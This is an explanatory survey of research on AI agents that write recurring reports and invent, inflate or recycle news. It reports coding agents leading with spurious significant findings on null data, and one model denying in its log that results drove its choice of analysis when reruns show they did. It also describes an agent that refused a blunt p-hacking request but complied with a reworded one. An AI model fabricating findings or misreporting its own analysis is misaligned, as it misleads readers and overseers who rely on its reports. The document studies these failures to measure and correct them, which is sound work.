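# Manufactured novelty in recurring reports written by AI agents

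## What counts as invented news in a recurring report

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code repository, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Companies and individuals now run such agents on a schedule, such as every morning or every Monday, to check the same sources each time and write up what has changed. A *recurring report* is one that an agent must deliver at fixed intervals on the same subject.

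In 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub announced Agentic Workflows, a feature for running agents on a code repository, and included an example agent that writes a daily status report. A short text file sets the schedule and lets the agent read the repository and post its report there. The file also contains plain-English instructions to write a report for the maintainers with recent activity, "goal reminders and highlights", recommendations and "actionable next steps". The sample report, from February 9, 2026, lists 2 new releases, 1,737 commits (saved changes to the code) from 16 contributors and 190 newly opened issues. A repository that busy always has highlights, but the same file would also run on a repository that nobody had touched for a week, and its instructions would still require highlights and next steps. The instructions don't cover what to write on such a day, although GitHub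 advises elsewhere in the announcement that instructions for reports should specify "when to stop".

Some systems check for new data before the model starts writing. In *Taxi* (2026), a system for analyzing records of agents' work, each scheduled "insight" report covers the data that arrived since the previous one. If none arrived, the run is marked up to date and stops. This check doesn't help when new data arrives but contains no news. The agent then has a full batch to investigate, and instructions to order its findings by how much they would surprise a competent reviewer.

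A *quiet period* is a reporting interval in which nothing happened that meets the report's stated threshold. Suppose a company's agent reads the regulators' websites every week and reports any change in what the company must do. In one year, 40 weeks are quiet and 12 have one real change each. The regulators still publish speeches and fix typos in the quiet weeks. *Manufactured novelty* is anything a report includes as news that was not news in that period, whether the agent invented it, inflated it, or presented something old as new.

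### What nobody has counted

The obvious way to measure invented news would be to follow one agent through a long series of reports, with the quiet periods known in advance, and count how often it reported news for those periods. As of December 2026, no known study has done this.

The closest study is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), in which an independent researcher documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. Four were fabrications, three of them in scheduled reports. The count includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, in about 70% of cases because a person read the output and found something odd. Wu has no count of quiet periods, so the four cases show that fabrication happens but can't be used to calculate a rate.

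*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through weeks of replayed news, market and social-media data, on tasks that included a daily digest and alerts about breaking news. It scored the alerts with F1, which falls both when an agent raises false alerts and when it misses real ones. The two models in the paper's closest comparison scored between about 9 and 16 out of 100, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they alerted too often or too rarely.

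*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent watches for an event, and in 20 of them the event never comes. Agents passed 70% to 100% of these 20, depending on the model and its tools. But each task concerns one event and lasts ten minutes by default, and a failure doesn't always mean that the agent invented an event. GPT-5.4 with a simple sleep tool had the lowest score, and it sometimes quit early and honestly reported that it had looked and not found the event.

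*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests whether an agent writing five successive annual financial reports falsifies figures when its survival is threatened. That pressure differs from having nothing to write about. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends that future systems disclose how often they chose to stay silent, which would supply a good part of the missing figure.

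The usable evidence therefore comes from closely related tasks, such as diagnosing a network that has no fault or reviewing code that has no bug. Applying it to weekly reports is an inference.

### Forms of manufactured novelty, and the opposite errors

The simplest form of invented news is a finding with no basis. One of Wu's scheduled jobs looked for themes across about 290 notes every night. One night a malformed character in scraped text broke a request to the model, and the server returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error messages into the channel where the next step expected its input. The model at that step, which had been prompted to find signals, received the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Another time, an evening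 digest announced a public release of the user's own project, under a version number that existed only in an internal changelog.

Both are cases of *hallucination*, which is fluent output from a language model that has no basis in its sources or in fact. Wu argues that the fault in these incidents lay in what the system fed the model, which continued plausibly from its input as it always does. Researchers more often treat hallucination as a property of the model itself. The most important fix for the "crisis" was a single redirection operator that sent error messages elsewhere. Some invented news therefore arises without any pressure to produce news, and when a finding looks strange, whoever runs the agent should check how data reaches the model before rewriting the prompt.

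Inflation is harder to catch, because the agent has found something real and only overstates its importance. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 help-desk tickets about nonexistent faults on emulated networks they had verified were healthy. In one ticket, users complain that their gateway drops out at random, though their machines reach it with no packet loss. The researchers gave the tickets to three troubleshooting agents. Claude Code diagnosed a fault in 11% of the healthy networks and SADE, an agent built for network diagnosis, in 24%. The researchers say the agents kept "probing until a benign condition can be promoted to a root cause". The tickets pushed these agents toward finding a fault, and a heading such as "highlights" may push a reporting agent toward finding a highlight, though that parallel is a guess.

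Ordinary reports can contain milder inflation. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) is a series of frequent posts under the byline of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, each presenting one scheduled agent. The September 10 post covers an agent that audits a codebase's documentation every day, and it describes "a steadily shrinking backlog" of undocumented symbols. The audits it cites found 6 issues on September 2, 3 on September 6 and 5 on September 10, which is not a steady decline. The backlog may still have shrunk, since one issue can cover a dozen undocumented functions, but the post gives no figures for the backlog itself.

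A finding can also be true, important and stale. A May 2026 post in GitHub's *Agent of the Day* series gives the example of a security scanner that runs at 2 AM, finds nothing new and emails a 47-page report identical to the previous day's. Every statement in such a report may be correct, but it misleads if the reader assumes it describes what happened yesterday, or if an agent rewrites the old finding under a new headline. An agent with no record of its earlier reports can do little to avoid this.

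An agent that never reported anything would avoid all of these errors, but it would produce *missed changes*, real changes that the report leaves out. Writing "no change" without having looked is also an error, even when the statement happens to be true.

| Error | What happened that week | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured novelty: invented | Nothing of substance | A new filing duty that appears in no source |
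| Manufactured novelty: inflated | A regulator fixed a typo in its guidance | "Regulator revises guidance" |
| Manufactured novelty: old as new | Nothing; the rule changed in March | The March change, as this week's news |
| Missed change | A new filing duty took effect | "No change" |
| "No change" without looking | Unknown to the agent, which never opened the regulator's site | "No change" |

### Why "no change" is not "I don't know"

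A *no-change report* states that the agent looked and found nothing that meets the threshold. It claims both that no rule changed this week and that the agent opened the places where a change would have appeared, while "I don't know" claims neither. A person can check the first claim against the regulators' sites and the second against a log of the agent's tool calls.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for writing enforceable specifications for business agents, turns this into a rule. While the agent runs, the system tags each required piece of evidence as resolved (it has a value), an empty match (the lookup worked but found nothing), a lookup error, or stale. If required evidence is missing, stale or contradictory, the agent must either abstain, withholding the conclusion and giving the reason, or pass the decision to a person. The rule is meant to stop an agent from diagnosing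 "no outage" when it could not reach the monitoring data.

Whether an empty match supports "no change" depends on what the source covers. If a regulator publishes its rules in an official gazette and the agent searched only the press releases, an empty result means very little. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) states that the scope of a claim of absence must match the source checked, and that a search with no hits, or a truncated view of a document, does not establish absence from content that nobody examined. The rule-watching agent can report that "these three regulators posted no new rules between June 1 and June 7" if it opened all three rule pages in full. It would need a wider search to report that "nothing changed in the industry".

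In Wu's longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. During the investigation, the operating system was also silently blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis pipeline recorded as normal. Wu concludes that a tool that cannot distinguish between finding nothing and being denied access will produce false reassurance.

Silence has the same defect. One of GitHub's daily agents checks a list of software tools for new versions, opens a proposed code change when it finds one, and otherwise posts nothing. Of five runs in early September 2026, three found nothing new and two failed outright. A maintainer who watched only for proposed changes could not have told the failures from the quiet days. Another of GitHub's agents recorded an explicit "no change" message on a day when no source files had changed. Such a message at least distinguishes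 a quiet day from a failed run, if it reaches the reader. In OpenClaw, the agent framework under Wu's assistant, the model's token for "nothing needs attention" never reaches the user, because the gateway strips it from outgoing messages.

A "no change" message does not prove that the agent looked, even if the message is correct. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) asked a model 39 questions about whether an expected event had taken place in a simulated company, such as someone writing a review after an incident. Without access to the company's records, the model scored 0.49 out of 1, close to chance. With search tools it scored 0.36. In one of the runs with search tools, the agent wrongly said that a page did not exist, without having opened it. Two other models, which were given only the question and the agent's answer, rated that answer 0.90 and 0.85. Agents also often search incompletely. In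 *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the agent left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

### How rare changes turn a modest error rate into mostly noise

Suppose the rule-watching agent reports news in 10 of the 40 quiet weeks and catches 11 of the 12 real changes. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of quiet periods for which it reports a finding, is 25%. Although it catches 92% of changes, 10 of the 21 news reports its reader receives in the year, or 48%, are false.

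The general formula needs three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of periods that hold a real change, $d$ the share of those changes that the agent catches, and $f$ the false alarm rate. If each report carries at most one finding, then

$$\text{false share of news reports} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,d}$$

With $p = 12/52$, $d = 11/12$ and $f = 10/40$, this gives 10/21. The result depends heavily on $p$, which the agent doesn't control. With the same error rates, 21% of the agent's news would be false in an industry with 26 changes a year, and 77% in one with 4. When a subject changes slowly, most of the news from even a tolerable agent is likely to be wrong.

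Catching the twelfth change would lower the false share only from 48% to 45%, while cutting the false alarms from 10 weeks to 2 would lower it to 15%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The agent is right in 41 of 52 weeks (79%), but a script that prints "no change" every Monday is right in 40 (77%) and misses every change. Anyone judging such an agent needs the false alarm rate and the share of missed changes as separate numbers.

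They also need a grader that looks at both. Developers train agents with a *reward*, a score for each attempt that makes high-scoring behavior more likely in future. The *grader* is the person, model or program whose score trains or selects the agent. *Specification gaming* means earning a high score by satisfying the literal terms of a measure without serving its purpose. Maldaner and colleagues foresaw this problem in their own benchmark. An agent that always announced the event nine and a half minutes into a ten-minute task would pass nearly every task that required only watching, regardless of what it had seen. They added the 20 uneventful tasks to discourage that strategy.

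Tseng and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 11% and 24% on healthy networks. At those rates, 29% to 47% of the rule-watching agent's news would be false if it still caught 11 changes. An agent may well raise fewer false alarms on a weekly schedule than when someone files a ticket insisting that something is broken.

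## Research updates that report effects or importance the evidence lacks

Research updates are a common kind of recurring report, in which an agent analyzes the data that have come in from a team's experiment or survey each week and writes up the results. Unlike an agent that diagnoses a fault in a healthy network, which must have misread something, an agent that analyzes data can reach a false finding without misreading anything, because one will turn up by chance if it looks in enough places. In a quiet period, the data contain only noise. Researchers can create such data deliberately and directly measure an agent's false alarm rate.

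### How a search turns noise into a finding

Suppose a shop changes the color of a button on its website, and the change doesn't affect what anyone spends. An agent compares the average spending of customers who saw the new button with that of customers who saw the old one. The averages will differ a little anyway, since no two groups spend exactly the same. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the button has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is 0.05 or less. When there is no real effect, a sound test still produces such a p-value 5% of the time.

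That 5% holds for one test chosen in advance. Suppose the agent also compares visits, returns, newsletter signups and so on, ten outcomes in all. If the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

*Specification searching* means trying several analyses and reporting the most significant one. It is also called p-hacking, particularly when done on purpose. If an agent tried ten analyses on fresh data every week for a year, and there were no real effects to find, it would report a false effect in about 21 of those weeks. An agent that ran one fixed test would do so in two or three. Every figure in the 21 false reports could be correct, but the reports would still mislead because they leave out the other nine tests.

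In practice the tests overlap, since customers who visit more also spend more, and overlapping tests produce fewer false positives than the formula gives. But an agent can also vary the subgroup, the time window and the adjustments for age or region, so it rarely has only ten analyses to choose from.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a behavioral dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested all pairwise correlations and group comparisons and led with the strongest result, which was that more educated people reported fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with ten variables has 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests on pure noise would produce at least one result that strong 58% of the time. The education pattern may well be real, but a p-value picked from that many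 tests is weak evidence for it. The agent did disclose that it had looked at every pair.

### What agents report when every effect is zero

The most direct test so far, in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), used 100 simulated datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment-support program. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, half of them randomly assigned to the program, and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect, because the equations that generated the outcomes did not include assignment to it.

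According to the prompt, the team "needs one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent was invited to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and asked to discuss the alternatives and the exploratory nature of the finding. An accompanying file specified the type of regression, but the agent could choose the outcome, sample and control variables. Four models each wrote one report per dataset, and 97 to 100 of each model's reports were usable.

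| Model | Reports leading with p ≤ 0.05 | Of those, share whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Tests the agent said it had run (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | 378 |

One test fixed in advance would have produced a significant result in about 5% of datasets. Running 18 independent tests, one for each outcome at each follow-up, would have produced at least one in 60% of datasets. Three of the four models exceeded 60%, presumably by also trying subgroups and alternative regressions.

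Opus 5.5 reported running the most tests but led with a significant result least often. Running many tests therefore doesn't by itself put a significant result in the headline, because the agent also has to choose to lead with it.

The third column matters as much as the second, because many readers of a weekly update stop after the first paragraph. Gunsilius and colleagues had another model read the first 800 characters of each report, with the statistics hidden, to check for a concrete reason to doubt the finding. Calling it exploratory did not count. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 83% of all Luna's reports opened with a significant false finding and no concrete warning, compared with about 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. In more than half of their reports of a significant finding, the two Claude models said in the opening that the finding failed a correction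 or was consistent with chance. These reports still lead with a false finding, but a careful reader wouldn't act on it.

Simulated data might have unusual features that change an agent's behavior, so the economists repeated the experiment with Luna on data from three published studies. In two, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, and in the third, they added a column for a treatment that never happened. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

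In one set of trials, the program did raise employment after 12 months, by 6.2 percentage points. Luna reported a significant result in all 99 usable datasets, but in 12 of them it picked an outcome that the program had not affected.

These are false alarm rates for an agent told to deliver a finding. The prompt described a team that "needs" one and did not include "there is none" as a possible answer. Many research updates create the same situation with a heading such as "key finding of the week". An agent allowed to report no finding could behave quite differently.

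In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave their agent that freedom. They took 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether people with children have fewer extramarital affairs. To remove any effect, they shuffled every column independently, so that a row might combine one person's age with another's income and any relationship between columns was accidental. GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed each shuffled dataset 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They instructed it to answer "no" when there was no evidence of a relationship.

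It mostly complied. The average score on shuffled data was between 7 and 32, depending on the dataset, well inside the "no" range. The researchers don't report how many individual runs ended in a "yes", so its false alarm rate can't be compared with the economists' rates. Some runs did end in a "yes", and the researchers attribute the vast majority of these to two causes.

An update can report an unsupported effect because the agent misread the statistics. In a run on the shuffled affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent ran two tests, which gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, nowhere near significant. It still wrote that the data provided evidence of a link and scored it 80.

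The other cause is specification searching. One dataset concerned whether children's tendency to copy others varies with age and culture. On the shuffled version, the agent found no effect of age in either of its two models and no difference between sites in the first model. In the second, a few of the eight sites differed (the smallest p-value was about 0.006), and the agent answered "a qualified yes" with a score of 70.

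A reader can catch the first kind of error from the report alone, since the p-values contradict the conclusion. To catch the second, the reader needs a count of everything the agent tried. The agent recorded most of its attempts in this run, but nothing forces agents to do this.

Asking for a confidence estimate didn't help much. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and predict how often a repeat would give a higher score. On shuffled data, its predictions were nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.18 with the repeats' results. Repeating the analysis was more informative. A scheduled report is normally a single run, and on the original, unshuffled data a single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11 questions. With 100 runs to examine, the researchers found that six of those questions failed at least one of their two checks.

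### The traces a search leaves, and a way to correct for it

Searching for a significant result also affects the distribution of p-values. The 0.05 threshold is a convention, so if analysts ignore it, p-values just below it should be about as common as those just above it. *Bunching*, an excess of p-values just below 0.05, suggests that someone kept trying different analyses until the result fell below the threshold.

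Gunsilius and colleagues ran a separate experiment on real data from a survey by the economists Card and Krueger. The survey covered 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify, once on the full data and then 3,000 times on random subsets of 150 restaurants. The reported p-values clearly bunched below 0.05. Nobody knows the true effect of the wage rise in these data, so the bunching is evidence that Luna searched for significant results, but not that its findings were false.

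The economists could also see which decisions made the results more significant. The agent could measure employment in four main ways, and could adjust for the restaurant chain or not. Luna chose an option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that option made the result most significant. None of these choices was wrong in itself, and a stronger model judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. A reviewer who checks only whether the reported analysis is defensible will therefore miss the problem, because the agent was choosing among defensible analyses.

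Their proposed correction relies on an agent's ability to start over without remembering the first attempt, which a human researcher can't do.

1. The agent analyzes the full data and saves the code for the analysis it chose.
2. The researcher draws many random subsets of the data and runs the saved code on each. In some subsets the analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally. In the rest it looks weaker.
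3. A fresh copy of the agent, with the same prompt, analyzes subsets of both kinds from scratch, and the researcher records how often it picks the same analysis again.

An agent that chooses its analysis on principle will pick it equally often in both kinds of subset. An agent that chooses by result will pick it more often where it looks good. Let $u$ be the original p-value, $a_1$ the share of reruns that pick the same analysis on the favorable subsets, and $a_0$ the share on the others. The corrected p-value is

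$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

If Luna picks the same analysis equally often on favorable subsets and on others ($a_1 = a_0$), the p-value doesn't change. In the minimum-wage experiment, Luna picked the same analysis in 12.6% of reruns on favorable subsets and 7.2% of reruns on the others. The correction is therefore mild, raising the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, the shares were 10.1% and 0.31%, so Luna hardly ever returned to its analysis unless the result was good. With those shares, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.25.

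A test based on the correction cut the false alarm rate from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% on the real datasets, but it missed more real effects than a test fixed in advance. With the smaller of the two real employment effects, the test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the corrected test confirmed a finding in only about half. With the larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%.

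Weekly use faces bigger obstacles. Each finding took 240 to 640 reruns of the agent in these simulations. The method doesn't cover time series, which make up any report that follows the same servers or sales figures from week to week. It also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis truthfully, which agents don't always do when they report on their experiments. Writing the exact analysis into the prompt avoids the selection problem altogether. The economists object that this gives up the flexibility people want from a coding agent. That seems a smaller loss in a recurring report, where the question is the same every week and the agent could still explore in a part of the report marked as exploratory.

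Agents often try to correct for their own searching with standard methods that make the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. On the data with no effects, Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied such a correction to nearly all their significant headline findings, and Luna to 58%. But the corrected figure appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of those reports, and the p-value that the agent returned as its official result was never the corrected one.

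The number of tests an agent corrects for is also somewhat arbitrary. On subsets of the restaurant data, Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests. On the full data it counted 26, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the rerun method gave 0.053. An agent's own correction can therefore hide a finding that had some evidence behind it, depending partly on how many tests the agent happened to run.

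### Why other studies found restraint

In other experiments, agents resisted pressure that had swayed human researchers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already tried to answer with the same survey data. Human teams opposed to immigration tended to find somewhat more negative effects. The researchers ran two coding agents, Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), 20 times each on the data. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs, and Codex did so in 3. Most of the agents' estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so "not supported" was a fair summary.

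The researchers then told each agent that it was a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates barely changed. The number of these verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases small enough to be due to chance.

A different instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs and Codex in only 5. Claude Code's estimates again hardly changed, with the share that were significantly negative rising from 19% to 26%. However, it drew its conclusions from them differently. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set beforehand, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant. Only 2 of 20 did so under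 the new instruction. In one run, it decided after producing the estimates to count how many pointed in the hypothesized direction, whether or not they were significant, and 16 of 18 did.

Newer models, however, seem to have stopped slanting their findings toward an assigned belief. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. Gunsilius and colleagues reran its immigration experiment and got much the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona.

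They had not stopped searching, though. The economists next asked Luna for a policy brief on behalf of a pro-immigration group and told it to "lead with the most compelling finding". Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate", which hurt the client's case. In its log, Luna called the extra regressions a "breadth check" and denied that the results had driven its decision. But the reruns showed that they had, since Luna was 2.4 times as likely to pick that analysis when its result was as favorable as it had been originally. Luna looked for a strong result, largely regardless of which side it supported. This bias is more relevant to recurring reports, because whoever schedules a weekly update usually wants news rather than support for an ideology.

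How bluntly the request is worded also affects what agents do. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) found that both agents refused when asked outright to produce a significant result, but complied when the request was reworded as a way of reporting uncertainty. Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar split. When given the restaurant data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding, it declined to choose on that basis in 97% of reruns, and the rerun method found no sign of selection in its choices. In one rerun it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". But when the prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", the same model led with a significant result in 74 of 100 trials with no effect.

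Two differences between those tasks could explain this. The restaurant prompt described specification searching almost by name, which a well-trained model can recognize and refuse, while the employment trial's prompt read like an ordinary request from a colleague. The restaurant study also had one question and a fairly obvious way to answer it, so a model that refused to search still had something to report. The employment trial had 18 outcomes and no main one. Sonnet sometimes recognized the restaurant data as Card and Krueger's, which could have helped it, but disguising the variable names and dates changed almost nothing.

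Most of the disagreement among these studies then seems to come from what the prompts allowed as an answer. Alizadeh and colleagues, in their neutral prompt, and Rewolinski and colleagues asked questions that "no" could fully answer, and their agents usually said no. The economists asked for a finding, which their agents usually found. Nobody has run both kinds of prompt on the same models and data, so part of the gap may come from the models or the datasets. I still expect the wording of the request to affect a weekly update more than any belief the request expresses.

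### Real findings that grow in the telling

A report can also overstate the size or scope of a real effect. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested this with simulated data on a merger whose true effect reached about 4.2 percentage points by the end of the period. Several models analyzed the data 30 times under each of several prompts. Among the best-performing models, prompts that pushed for a positive result tended to inflate the estimated effect, and prompts that pushed the other way shrank it toward zero. In the immigration study, by contrast, a stated belief did not change the estimates. The merger question left more room for honest disagreement about size. The effect grew gradually, so a simple average over the whole period is much lower than the effect at the end, and an agent can report either figure without inventing anything.

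A summary can overstate how widely a result applies as well as how large the effect is. If a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 40 adults over six weeks, a summary stating that "the drug reduces pain" leaves out who was studied and for how long. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals had, and the worst three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

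Those models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The mechanism is still worth watching for, because an agent that has to fit a result into a one-line highlight cuts the qualifications first. The immigration study is more recent evidence of a related problem. In it, Claude Code went from rejecting a hypothesis to supporting it on nearly the same numbers, but only when explicitly instructed to.

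*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) used company reports and earnings calls to examine whether distorted summaries change what people do. According to *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), an investor's account of the study, language models condensed the management discussion in the quarterly reports of the 100 largest US companies into the 20 most important points, with instructions to preserve the direction of the investment decision. A second model then recommended buying, holding or selling the stock, once from the summary and once from the full text. A quarter to a third of the recommendations differed between the two.

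Some of that is random variation. When the second model read the same full text again, its recommendation changed in about 11% of cases for the quarterly reports and 9% for the earnings calls. Klement attributes this to hallucination, which seems too harsh, since a model can change its recommendation on a borderline stock without making anything up. Subtracting those rates leaves very roughly 15 to 20 percentage points attributable to the summary. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, summarizing methods that shortened the text by deleting words did worst, and two more elaborate prompts for the summarizer changed fewer decisions than a plain request did. The models that made the decisions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small and cheap.

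A summary can change a recommendation in either direction. Leaving out a warning exaggerates the good news and can turn "hold" into "buy", while a summary that omits good news can turn "buy" into "hold", which may be a missed change. The flip rate counts both the same way, so it measures how much summaries distort, not how often they exaggerate. To find out whether their own agent exaggerates, someone would have to record the direction of each change and whether the full text or the summary was closer to the truth.

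## Audit reports that find faults in sound code

Survey data rarely come with a known answer, but anyone can run a program and compare its output with what it should produce. Researchers can give a reviewing agent a program they know is correct and see whether the agent reports a fault. The false alarm rate is the share of correct programs that the agent rejects. Accepting a faulty program is equivalent to missing a change.

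### A large bias, measured with tests that never ran

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models short Python programs, each with a plain-English statement of what it should do. The programs came in pairs, one correct and one buggy, from the public benchmarks HumanEval, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) and QuixBugs. The models could read the code but not run it. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement, yes or no. The longest asked the same question, then asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was "no".

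On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 60.7% when they also had to explain and fix. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26% to 73%. The longer prompt helped the models catch slightly more bugs, as the share of buggy programs they accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the mistaken rejections by the reason the model gave. In nearly half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that nobody had stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen concluded that detailed prompts bias models toward finding fault. The longest prompt also required an explanation and a repair after a "no" but nothing more after a "yes". They didn't test whether this caused the increase.

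In November 2026, Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the study with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It used the original programs and prompts, added Java versions of the HumanEval programs, and checked beforehand whether the "correct" programs were correct.

Each MBPP test put three assertions, which are statements that raise an error when a result is wrong, inside a function that the released code never called. The check therefore passed every program that loaded, including 252 of the supposedly buggy ones. Once Farrag called the assertions, all the buggy programs failed, and so did 26 of the 533 "correct" ones. Those 533 entries also contained only 91 distinct correct programs, so one bad label could count against the same reviewer several times.

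Farrag then ran every program against the strongest public tests available and dropped those whose results contradicted their labels. Some defective programs remained. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

So Farrag looked for valid inputs that would break the 135 programs that had passed this audit but that at least one model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. Of those programs, 77 were defective and another 29 were ambiguous. In 29 of the 39 programs whose defects were found at this stage, a model had already named the defect, and the benchmark had counted its answer as an error.

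| Models and labels | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels audited with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, disputed labels checked against the requirement | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Newer models are the most likely reason for the drop from 60.7% to 20.3%, although the sampling settings and system prompts changed too. Bad labels can't explain it, because both figures use the same programs and scoring. The further drop to 5.9% comes largely from correcting the labels, although the audited figures also include the Java programs and use a stricter method of reading the verdicts. Much of the apparent bias toward finding fault therefore came from using older models and marking reviewers down for correct answers.

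The figures in the last row may be slightly too low. Farrag searched hardest for defects in programs that models had rejected, so a defective program that every model accepted could still count as a correct acceptance. Some programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for Java to store. If those count as correct, the rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

### What remains after the correction

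On Farrag's corrected labels, all six models still rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The increase ranged from 2.6 percentage points (Luna) to 8.3 (Qwen 3.8 Flash). The longer prompt multiplied the average false alarm rate by about 1.6, similar to the 1.45 in the original study.

Both prompts caught about 99% of the buggy programs. The longer prompt raised more false alarms, but it also produced explanations and fixes that help a developer find and repair the bug. Model judges found that 99.5% of its explanations for correct rejections identified the actual defect, and 93.1% of its proposed fixes passed the tests. For a developer who reads the explanation, this help is worth the extra false alarms. An automated pipeline that uses only the verdict gets the extra false alarms without the help.

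Acting on a false alarm can also create a real fault. The models proposed 121 fixes for programs in which Farrag had found no defect, and 35 of the resulting programs failed their tests or would not run. An audit agent with permission to change code could introduce a bug into a sound program and then report that bug in its next audit.

Jin and Chen suggested using the proposed fixes to filter out false alarms. The filter runs the original program and the fix on the same inputs, and cancels the rejection if the two behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. In their study, this removed more than half of the false alarms on every benchmark. In Farrag's replication, it removed only 62 of 195, partly because many of the remaining alarms counted as false concerned real defects. The filter also cancelled 11 correct rejections of buggy programs.

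The choice of model matters more than any of this. With the longer prompt and audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Luna had the highest rate of the six models, at 27%, and also had the highest rate in the economists' simulated trials.

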